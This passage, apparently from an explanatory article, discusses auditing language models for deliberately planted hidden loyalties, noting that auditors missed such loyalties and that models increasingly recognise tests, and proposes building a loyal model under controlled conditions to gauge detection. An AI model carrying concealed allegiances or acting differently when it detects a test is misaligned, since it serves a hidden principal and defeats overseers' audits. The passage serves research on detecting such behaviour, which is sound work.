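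An audit that found no loyalties would also be weak evidence, because auditors missed the ones that Lamerton and Roger had deliberately put in, and models increasingly recognise tests. Researchers can avoid both problems by trying to build a broadly loyal model under controlled conditions and checking whether it pursues its principal's interests in situations that its training didn't cover. They could then measure what current methods can do without guessing how hard DeepSeek or Alibaba tried. A success could help people with worse motives, so one of Kwon's co-authors suggests that researchers publish their studies of such models but not how they made them.
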